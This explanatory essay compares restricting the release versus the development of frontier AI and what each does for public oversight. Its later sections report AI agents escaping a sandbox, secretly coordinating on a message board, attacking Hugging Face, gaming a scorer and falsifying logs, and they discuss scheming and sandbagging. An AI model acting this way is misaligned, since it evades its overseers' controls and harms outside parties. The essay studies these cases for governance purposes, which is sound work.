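# Restricting the release or the development of powerful AI, and what each does for public oversight

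## What is the difference between restricting release and restricting development?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable built so far. It can write software, summarise documents, answer scientific questions and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the few companies that build them.

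Governments can restrict powerful AI models at two points. They can restrict release, which lets a company build a model and use it privately but requires it to meet some condition before offering the model to anyone else. Or they can restrict development, by setting conditions on how the company trains a model or uses it in-house. So far lawmakers have mostly chosen to restrict release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared four American and European frameworks that legislators enacted or proposed in 2025, and found that rules of this kind mainly address systems used by people outside the company. The choice matters because a model can do useful work inside the company well before its release.

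### The life of a model

Training comes first. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model processes huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In post-training, the developers refine the model with further examples and rewards, testing it between rounds until it performs as they want. Only the people building the model can use it at this point, and outsiders hear of a training run only if the company announces it or somebody leaks it. Training is easy to delay. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January. A company can also stop a run halfway and delete the partly trained model, losing the money already spent.

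"Development" here means training and improving a model, up to and including the finished weights, which are the files that training produces. Anyone with a copy of these files and enough computing power can run the model, so who can use it depends on who can get the files. At this stage, outsiders know only what the company tells them. Deleting the weights completely reverses development, unless someone has already stolen a copy.

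Internal use often begins before training ends. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, and that uptake grew over time. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public did. Employees may work with versions that have fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. They may also let the model read private code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. None of this is visible from outside. Kwon and Casper point out that users, journalists and independent researchers steadily generate evidence about a product on the market, but none about a system they cannot access. The company can withdraw the model from its staff at any time, but the code, data and successor models that the model helped to make remain.

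The next stage may be limited external release, which gives access to selected outside partners, testers or officials but not to the public. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos. The model's first version went into internal use on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures notes blog that argues against holding such models back. On 7 April, Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a document that sets out a model's test results and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release the model generally because of its skill at cyberattack. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company instead gave access to selected technology partners under the name Project Glasswing, so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. From April, almost nobody who read about the model could check the published claims.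 A company can end a partner's access at any time, but the partner keeps what it has learned.

Public release means general availability to customers or the public. It takes two forms, which differ greatly in how far a company can reverse them. In the first, the model stays on the company's computers and people reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Knowledge about the model spreads quickly because every user can observe what it does. The company can still switch the service off. In June 2026, Anthropic took its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Switching off the service stops only future use, and by then rivals may have trained their own models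 on the outputs, a technique known as distillation.

In the second form of release, the company publishes the weights for anyone to download. People with suitable hardware can then run the model, study it or remove its safeguards without needing permission or leaving a record with the company. Neither the company nor a government can recall every copy, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing such "open-weight" models, describes this access as permanent and widely distributed.

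Many models stop partway along this path. A company may keep a model to itself for a few months or, as Pistillo observes, never release it.

### What "deployment" means

Much of the literature uses "deployment" for several of these stages. In SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a company's own use does not count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word for both internal and external use, and reserves "model release" for giving others access to the underlying model. A headline saying that a company has "delayed deployment" could therefore describe two situations that are nearly opposite for public oversight. Either everyone is waiting to use the model, including the company's engineers, or the engineers are already using it while the public waits.

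The meaning of "internal deployment" is also unsettled. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and Kwon and Casper follow them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to "exclusively" because a model on sale to the public may also be writing training data or training code for its successor inside the company. Outsiders then have the same interest in how much autonomy it has there and who checks its work as they would with an unreleased model. They propose defining an internally deployed model as one that a developer uses for privileged tasks, meaning work that shapes the developer's own research, development or core infrastructure. For models that only the developer (or almost only the developer)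 can use, they suggest the separate term "unreleased".

Their objection seems right, and the simplest remedy is to name the stage. *Internal use* means use of a model inside the company that built it, including for research, whether or not customers also have it. Many sources call this internal deployment. An *unreleased* model is one that has not been released to the public, even if some partners already have it. Charnock and colleagues use the term slightly more narrowly. *AI research automation* is the use of AI systems to do part or all of the work of building better AI systems. It is a kind of internal use, but it needs its own name because so much of the dispute is about it.

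### Two kinds of rule

Release-based regulation imposes its main duties or prohibitions when a company offers a model to people outside the company. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up a framework of this type, under which federal officials may examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to 30 days before public release. O'Brien reported that the order made participation voluntary and that officials had not finished the framework.

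Such vetting applies to public release, whether as a service or as a download. It does not restrict training, storing finished weights or internal use, so a company could run its new model in-house throughout the 30 days. Limited external release is a borderline case. The order refers to vetting before public release, but that same month OpenAI, at the administration's request, released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI called this temporary and said it should not become the long-term default.

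Development-based regulation applies to training or internal use, whether or not the company ever releases the model. The term is somewhat loose, since internal use can continue long after the weights are final. An example is the waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026. For 14 days, the company will not use a new frontier model to improve future ones, though Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. The commitment is voluntary, but a legislature could write the same rule into a statute.

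The wait applies only to using the new model internally to automate AI research. It does not restrict training the model and, as The Straits Times described it, sets no condition on release. In principle, customers could have a model before its developer is allowed to use it for that research. This reverses the usual order, and *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends this reversal for models that can do all or nearly all of AI research by themselves.

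A single law can impose both release-based and development-based duties, so it makes more sense to sort individual duties than whole statutes. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they make a new frontier model available to third parties. It also requires the largest developers to send the state a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The first duty is release-based and the second is development-based.

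### What public oversight consists of

Public oversight is the ability of people outside a company to judge the risk of what it is building and change the outcome. This requires knowledge of the company's work, time to respond, and the power to intervene. A rule can provide one of these without the others.

Somebody who has read a model's system card knows less about it than somebody who has tested it, and an official may know things that the public does not. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* that the small federal centre that evaluates frontier models in the United States, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research. Voters and independent scientists therefore do not learn from the centre what its staff find in their tests. California's summaries are similarly limited, because the law exempts them from public records requests.

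Response time is the interval between the moment when outsiders learn of a capability and the moment when action would come too late. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has urged Congress to set up an early-warning system because dangerous capabilities can arise undetected during development and defenders need as long as possible to prepare. Delaying a model's release can lengthen or shorten response time. If the danger begins when strangers get hold of the model, the delay postpones the deadline for action and gives outsiders more time. But if outsiders would have learned of the capability only by using the model, they find out later and have less time to act.

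Power to intervene is the legal and practical means to stop or change what a company does. The June 2026 directive showed that the American government could get two models off the market within days. It is less clear whether the government could have stopped Anthropic's engineers from using them as easily. *Beware delaying public deployment* acknowledges that the directive may also have slowed internal use, though it did not restrict development.

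All three depend in part on the internal-public gap, which is the difference, in capability or in time, between a company's best internal model and the best model the public can use. The gap is easier to measure in time. GPT-4's gap was six months by the count above, and the first version of Mythos had been in internal use for four months, with no public release, when the AI Futures post appeared. Both figures are rough because they count from the start of one model's internal use and don't account for whether a rival released an equally good model in the meantime. If a rival did, the gap is smaller than the delay.

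The other unit is points on a capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. Examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI maintains, and Anthropic's own version, the AECI. An index like the ECI estimates a capability $C_m$ for each model and a difficulty $D_b$ for each benchmark together, so that the expected scores $\sigma(a_b(C_m - D_b))$ are as close as possible to the observed scores. Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $a_b$ measures how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A plain average would mislead because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful.

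The gap between a company's internal and public models can stay the same in months while growing in points. Suppose a company always releases a model four months after developing it, and its models gain one point a month. The gap is four months, or four points. If automating AI research then doubles the pace to two points a month, the gap is still four months but grows to eight points, and each release brings a bigger jump. Measuring the gap in points also requires running benchmarks on the unreleased model, which outsiders can't do without the company's cooperation.

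Supporters of release-based rules argue that a model endangers the public mainly once outsiders, including malicious ones, can use it, so a test before release catches the danger while the company can still withhold the model. Critics argue that a model able to speed up AI research can do its most important and most dangerous work before release. They say that restricting only release leaves this work unchecked and the public unaware of it as private progress continues.

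## Why regulate public release rather than development?

Some early proposals covered both development and release. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), 24 researchers, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, suggested rules for the whole life of a frontier model, from training to the period after release. They gave three reasons for treating these models as a special case: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, it is hard to stop a model in wide use from causing harm, and models can spread quickly, which lets people get around safeguards.

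"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) proposed that experts from inside and outside the industry write safety standards, that companies register with regulators and report on what they are building, and that a public authority enforce the standards through penalties or licences. It was more tentative about licensing training than release, suggesting "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI". Most of its suggested standards also concerned the decision to release. A company would test its model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide whether to release it freely, release it with safeguards or withhold it. For future models, the paper suggested some earlier duties, such as assessing risks before training and avoiding large jumps in capability between generations.

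Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, replied that July in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which objected to any rule that tries to make models themselves safe. He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that it will never help someone do harm. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee will end up allowing the public only a narrow service, such as a chatbot, instead of direct access to the model. The staff of a few companies will still be able to retrain the full model, study its weights and use it to build the next one, so their lead will grow. Anyone who needs the full model to compete will try to steal it, spend about $100 million training their own, or get a job with the people who control it. Licensing development would make all this worse, because newcomers would need permission to catch up. Howard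 also thought the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

He wanted governments to regulate use instead. People would be liable for harm they did with a model, high-risk applications would face extra rules, and anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He also favoured publishing powerful models openly, so that many more people could use them for defence.

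Howard's argument only partly supports release-based rules. Supporters of these rules agree with him that the state should not license training. But restricting release also leaves insiders with the full model while the public waits or gets a restricted version, which is the outcome he feared.

### The case for a gate at release

Most misuse requires a user outside the company that developed the model. A fraudster, for example, cannot use a model that only OpenAI's engineers can access. Howard went further, arguing that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model is a mathematical function that does nothing until somebody uses it.

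Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, explains in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) why governments shouldn't simply wait for users to break the law. He imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to respond to each one, while the developer might have had little or no duty to prevent any of them. Ball uses the example to argue for duties on developers in general, but it applies well to a required check before release, because that one check can prevent harm that would otherwise multiply.

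This argument is strong for misuse by people outside the company but weaker for anything that happens inside it, since employees are users too. If harm comes from use, as Howard says, then running a model in-house to help build its successor is also use, and restrictions on public release do not cover it.

Release is also easier to detect than development. A company cannot offer a model to the public in secret, so a regulator doesn't need inspectors to discover that the rule applies. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people apply AI within a country, but argues that controls on developing more capable systems face a verification problem that earlier controls on dual-use technology did not. Howard went further, arguing that limits on training are unenforceable because volunteers could pool the graphics chips in their gaming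 computers over the internet.

Howard's point is weak at the frontier, where training runs are so large that few companies can do them. Ball thinks this small number makes frontier development relatively easy for regulators to track. A government can find the data centres, but it can't easily see what the companies are doing in them.

Even a release is not always a single, clear event. Ball notes that developers adjust their models' weights almost weekly, so a law has to specify which changes count. For example, Anthropic's legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would require a developer to publish a new system card if it released a model for general access that was materially more capable than its earlier models or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model.

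A third argument is that regulators can test a finished model before its release, but when approving a training run they can only forecast what it will produce. Anderljung and colleagues stressed that such forecasts are unreliable. Amodei raises the same problem for legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he says that legislation drafted in 2023 or 2024 ran a high risk of creating pointless paperwork while missing the most serious dangers. He says Anthropic has met this problem several times in its own voluntary policies. He thinks a company given a rigid list of requirements for future models could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little.

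That is a good reason to test finished models, but it doesn't show that release is the right time to do it. Testers could learn just as much by examining the same weights before the company's own staff start using them. A single test also isn't enough. Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies to repeat their assessments because they expected people to find new ways of enhancing models after release.

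Release-based rules also preserve most of developers' freedom to experiment. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how advocates of regulating only the uses of AI want developers to have this freedom, without licences or extensive technical standards. Under release-based rules, nobody needs permission to train a model, try a new method or study a dangerous system in the laboratory. This freedom also covers automating AI research, so its value depends on how dangerous that work is.

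Finally, governments already have agencies that test products before they go on sale. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. The comparison is politically useful because legislators know roughly what such an agency would do.

The comparison with other regulated industries supports a release-only rule less well than it first appears to. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, points out that the Food and Drug Administration's process runs from preclinical research through clinical trials to monitoring after a drug goes on sale. Nuclear companies need a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. A faithful copy of either system would involve the regulator before the product was finished. Also, unlike a prototype aircraft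 in a hangar, an unreleased AI model may well help to build its successor.

### The proposals of 2026

By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that all three also favoured a body that could limit access to systems it judged too dangerous, though they disagreed about who should hold that power.

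Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would give it to a new standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes that industry provide most of the money, so that the body can afford good engineers and enough computing power. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board.

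The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Companies would voluntarily share such models for review up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in the June executive order. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for cyberattack skills, biological threats, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. It would develop the first tests in consultation with the companies. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

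Once the process had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass the review before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis adds that the system could be "ratcheted up" if the danger grew, even to coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly supported the plan, according to TechCentral. The same report quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who says that similar international bodies worked because members faced real consequences for not complying. Hassabis's voluntary phase includes no such consequences. He also doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. The compulsory phase could keep a Chinese company's service off the American market, but it could not recall weights the company had already published.

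Amodei wants a public authority with legal power from the start. His proposal, based on the Federal Aviation Administration, would require third-party testing for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Government staff or government-licensed private organisations could do the testing. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

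Anthropic's framework covers developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and who earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish a report on all four risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, examine the company's most capable models and publish an opinion. A government agency would then look for specific violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator with too little access, or a finding that a model still poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

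Unlike aircraft certification, none of Anthropic's options makes every release wait for the agency's approval. The agency mostly reacts to reports and evaluations, so a company with a clean record could release a model first and answer the agency's questions afterwards. But the framework covers more than a pure release rule does, because the six-monthly reports must include any internal model substantially riskier than those on sale. It is unclear whether the agency could ban internal use, because the proposed remedy is a ban on "deployment", a word that Anthropic uses elsewhere in the document for internal use as well.

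OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The evaluator in that plan could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written after Anthropic announced Mythos, Ball argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for a single licensing body to handle. He also expects both the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on it. In his 2025 paper, he argues that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and many others, and that an agency able to block models would give all of them one place to lobby. They might, for instance, persuade it to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with their work. He also doubts that Congress would fund the agency properly, citing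 the office that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has too little money and outdated computers despite support from both parties.

Ball's alternative relies on private verification. In the 2025 version, the government authorises several private bodies, each with its own way of checking developers, and a developer may choose one to oversee it. If that body certifies that the developer meets a high standard of care, the developer gains protection from lawsuits over harm that customers do with its models. Developers who decline can still release models, but without the protection. In the later article, Ball wants national transparency rules, federal testing for national security risks, and a network of private organisations that inspect the largest companies to check their safety claims.

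Private verification has an obvious weakness if companies can choose their own verifiers. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a reply to Ball, warns of "illusions of independence". Anthropic, whose plan would also use private evaluators, suggests that the government rate them and assign the best ones to companies at random. Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorise and oversee the private bodies, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Ball wrote both pieces before he joined OpenAI, a move Page reported in The Free Press in June 2026.

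Ball, one of the best-known critics of licensing AI models, too thinks oversight should begin before release. His plan doesn't require models to pass a check before they are released, but it covers more of what happens before release than Hassabis's does. Ball thinks regulation should apply to the company, including its research practices and all its models, "whether for internal or public deployment".

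### Approval regulation and American law

Hassabis's compulsory phase is a form of approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, define this as a system that sets minimum requirements for experiments on a product and bases a government licence at least partly on those experiments. The company must produce the evidence, and the product stays off the market until the regulator accepts that evidence. Carpenter and Ezell think a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI poorly. Amodei's plan is similar but looser, since it requires tests but no licence for each release.

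Mark and Scher examined how American courts would treat such a system, including approval requirements for training a model, publishing its weights and offering it through a programming interface. Their first concern was the First Amendment, which protects speech, because courts have sometimes treated software as speech. In the 1990s a programmer challenged a law that required him to get a licence before exporting Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed that software can be expression. The appeals court excluded object code, which gives instructions to a machine and communicates nothing to people. The government withdrew before the Supreme Court could rule, so the question remains open. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

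If the courts find that the First Amendment protects AI models, an approval requirement would be a "prior restraint", a government restriction on expression before it happens. Mark and Scher expect an approval system to survive as an *administrative* prior restraint, a licensing procedure with safeguards for the applicant. They are much less confident about a law that classified AI research as secret. Courts would treat this as a *classic* prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

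This gives supporters of release-based rules some legal reassurance, though less than they might hope for. The constitutional difficulty arises mainly when the government restricts the publication of ideas. Mark and Scher do not find that a licence requirement for training would fail a constitutional challenge that one for release would survive.

Mark and Scher see the larger obstacle in administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance, so no existing agency could safely stretch an old statute to cover AI approval. Even with a new statute, ordinary rulemaking may be too slow, because the models described in the rules would go out of date while the agency drafted those rules and defended them in court. They consider the due process risk small, but advise Congress to state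 exactly when a developer becomes entitled to an approval.

Opponents also fear abuse. The Cato Institute (2026) predicts that an AI counterpart of the FDA would punish companies the government dislikes, and considers this especially dangerous for a product people use to express themselves. Anthropic's framework tries to prevent such abuse. In one version, the agency could act only on listed violations, and only by going to court. Such protections cause delays, which are less of a problem under a release gate than under most rules because the model stays off the market during the dispute. Under Anthropic's plan, the model may already be on sale, so the company suggests fast-tracked lawsuits and temporary orders for imminent dangers.

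### Can a release gate slow development?

A release gate leaves training legal, but it might still slow development indirectly. It could cut the revenue that pays for training or make it politically easier to control development later.

The effect on revenue depends heavily on the length of the delay. Suppose a company's revenue grows at a steady rate $g$ because its public models keep improving, and a gate delays every release by $d$ years. The company still releases models as often as before, only later, so at any moment it earns a fraction $e^{-gd}$ of what it would have earned without the gate. If its revenue triples every year, a 30-day delay costs it about 9% and a six-month delay about 42%. These figures are probably too high, because the company also keeps gaining customers for its older models. A 30-day review would therefore reduce its training budget little, especially if investors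 are paying for training in the hope of profits years away.

Refusing release is a stronger threat than delaying it, because a company that expects its model to fail has a reason to train it differently or not to train it at all. A ban on all further releases, as Anthropic suggests, would be stronger still. The threat restrains development only if the tests are hard enough to fail, the company can predict during training what would fail them, its competitors face the same rule, and it has no other good way to earn money from the model. Hassabis's requirement applies only to the American market, so a company could sell elsewhere. It might also sell access to selected partners, if the law did not count that as release. Google can pay for training out of its other businesses, and a government can pay for it without selling the model.

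The revenue argument is weakest for AI research automation. A company that builds a model mainly to speed up its own research doesn't need to sell it, because it can recover the cost by releasing a better model that the research produces. A release gate could even speed up this research, since the chips that would have served the new model's customers are available for research until the release.

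The political argument has more to support it. Running a release gate would give a government trained testers, legal definitions of a frontier model and a working relationship with the companies, all of which it would need for stricter rules. Hassabis presents his standards body partly as this kind of preparation, and Amodei wants present policy to lay the foundations for a faster response to new dangers. Anthropic set a small precedent when it supported laws that only required transparency in 2025 and then asked for binding tests a year later, partly because the risks had become clearer. Even Ball, who objects to a central regulator, assumes that this mechanism works, because he fears that others could use the regulator to slow AI down.

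A gate on release could instead satisfy the public's demand for action and so remove the pressure for anything stronger. Wheeler warns that a process limited to the companies gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something". If an industry-funded body were asked to organise a slowdown, its members would have to give up income. They would probably also need protection from antitrust law because, as Ball notes, companies run an antitrust risk merely by sharing safety information with one another.

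The release gate can lead to control of development only if somebody has legal authority over training, which Congress would have to grant in advance or very quickly. Mark and Scher recall that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration only after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. To act before a disaster, a government would need to agree on the warning signs beforehand and be able to notice them. The body Hassabis proposes would test models companies intend to release. If the warning signs first appeared in a model a company kept for its own use, the testers would have no reason to see it.

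## How can an AI system be dangerous before it is released?

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay of January 2025, sets out the basic case against relying on tests just before release. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Testing a product just before release works well when most of the danger comes from customers or from mass adoption, as it does with cars, toys and medical devices.
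2. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while its developer is only storing it or using it in-house.
3. A test just before release comes after the company has trained the model, and often after its staff have started using it.
4. Such a test therefore can't keep the public safe by itself, and companies need safeguards that start earlier.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, because supporters of release-based rules could accept the first and the third is a matter of dates. METR defended the second premise by comparing powerful AI to dangerous germs and nuclear technology, whose developers must take strict security measures long before anyone uses the results. It cited no case in which an unreleased AI model had harmed outsiders.

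METR accepted that tests before release are probably necessary and wanted companies to keep running them. Such tests can stop outsiders from using a model for cybercrime and prevent knowledge about weapons of mass destruction from spreading widely. But METR complained that AI companies' safety policies and the work of outside evaluators, including its own, had concentrated on testing before release.

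### Three routes to harm

A thief can take a model's weights as soon as training produces them, which may be months before anybody tests the model for release. Testing wouldn't prevent the theft, because it measures what the model can do, not how well the company guards its computers. The safeguards a company adds for its customers don't help much either, since someone with the weights can remove them. METR notes that the risk of theft makes training harder to undo than use. A company can end the danger from its employees' access to a model by ending that access, but if it stops training, somebody could still steal the weights it already has.

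The risk of theft is a reason to start protecting a model's weights well before release, though the risk continues once the model is on sale as a service. METR concedes that secrecy gives an unreleased model some protection. Companies differ in how well they guard their weights. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that also covers AI risk, reports in *Landmark new METR report* (2026) that in May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access, and Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. It knew of no such rule at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

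Employees might also misuse a model for personal gain or to advance a cause, and those who already have access can do so before the release test takes place. METR doubted that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research's April 2025 primer on internal deployment, mentions an employee who gives a model standing instructions to serve the employee's own interests, or who alters the next model's training data so that it and its successors stay loyal to that employee. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an insider who removes a model's safeguards and has it organise a large cyberattack.

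Testing the model earlier would not solve this problem, because the danger comes from the person using it. METR recommends monitoring internal use instead. Concerns about theft and insider misuse still rest mainly on argument, since the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 involved neither a thief nor a malicious employee.

The remaining danger comes from the model itself. A model can learn unintended goals if its developers mistakenly reward the wrong behaviour, or if its good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. METR feared that such a model, working inside the company, might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. It could do so during internal use or even training, so a test just before release would come too late to catch it.

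The test might also mislead developers. Apollo's researchers call an AI system "scheming" if it secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills so that its developers impose fewer safeguards. By April 2025, researchers had seen only clumsy forms of scheming, in controlled experiments. Transformer considers scheming a less likely cause of misbehavior than a model trying too hard to follow orders. The incidents of 2026 mostly fit the second explanation.

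### Why the same model can be more dangerous inside the company

Apollo's primer distinguishes internal use from public use by three features: weaker safeguards, privileged access and privileged application.

A model used inside a company may have weaker safeguards than a released one because staff can use it before the company has added them. Staff also have a reason to leave safeguards off, since these often make a model less capable. A company that sells an unsafe product risks damaging its reputation and losing customers, but it has less to lose from an unsafe tool that only its staff use. The internal version may also have far more power to act than the released one, and might be able to change the systems that monitor it.

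A company may give all its staff, a few teams or only its leaders privileged access to the model. Some of the users may be other AI systems. Limiting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but also the number who would notice misuse.

Privileged application concerns what a developer uses its unreleased AI system for. The system might answer an employee's questions, take over part of a project, or work as an independent colleague that makes its own decisions. Apollo was most concerned about the use of AI to automate AI research.

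These features can reinforce one another. A model that complies with any request poses a limited danger if one researcher is studying its answers, but a much greater one if it can also run code on the company's network. Apollo's researchers admitted that much of this was speculative because companies published so little about internal use. The 2026 disclosures supplied some of the missing evidence.

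### An unreleased model posts its results

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an unreleased model built to work by itself for long periods. During an internal test, the model found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's public rules said to post them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model followed the public rules. To do so, it had to get past a barrier meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up, but this one got through in about an hour.

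OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others working on the same benchmark had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 submitted during another company's test. The incident did little harm, but OpenAI could not take the information back.

Transformer calculated that OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, which would date the incident to 11 May or earlier. About two months before the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the same model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but didn't mention any misbehaviour. Between the announcement and the disclosure, outsiders knew about the model's talent but not about its tendency to get around restrictions.

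OpenAI argued that the episode showed the value of gradual deployment. Its existing tests had missed the problem, which it discovered because a few people were using the model under supervision. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and began monitoring whole tasks instead of single actions before restoring limited access. This is a reasonable defence of limited internal use, and it is compatible with METR's advice to test models before *widespread* internal use. But the episode also shows that testing earlier helps only if the testers know what to look for.

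### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI intended to keep them off the internet. It had switched off the filters that stop its products from helping with dangerous cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

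Warning signs had appeared two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, on 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared software library asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began to use the library as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the library to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed both the messages and some of the forbidden internet use.

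On 26 June, agents in a cyberattack test took control of the library. A security alert followed the next day, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' heavy traffic crashed the library on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence linking its own agents to the attack, and it said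 so publicly the next day. It has since acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and aimed to trick the automatic scorer into passing them.

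METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, although early accounts, including one by Fortune (2026), said they were searching Hugging Face for the test's answers. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their assigned tasks. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records METR evaluated. But they were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

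METR took no payment, but its investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published version, and the agreed scope did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and warned that these agents were often unreliable.

OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research prototype that only a few of its staff used and that it did not intend to release. A rule requiring approval before release would never have applied to that prototype. Greenblatt estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did offer to customers, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

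### Three more organisations

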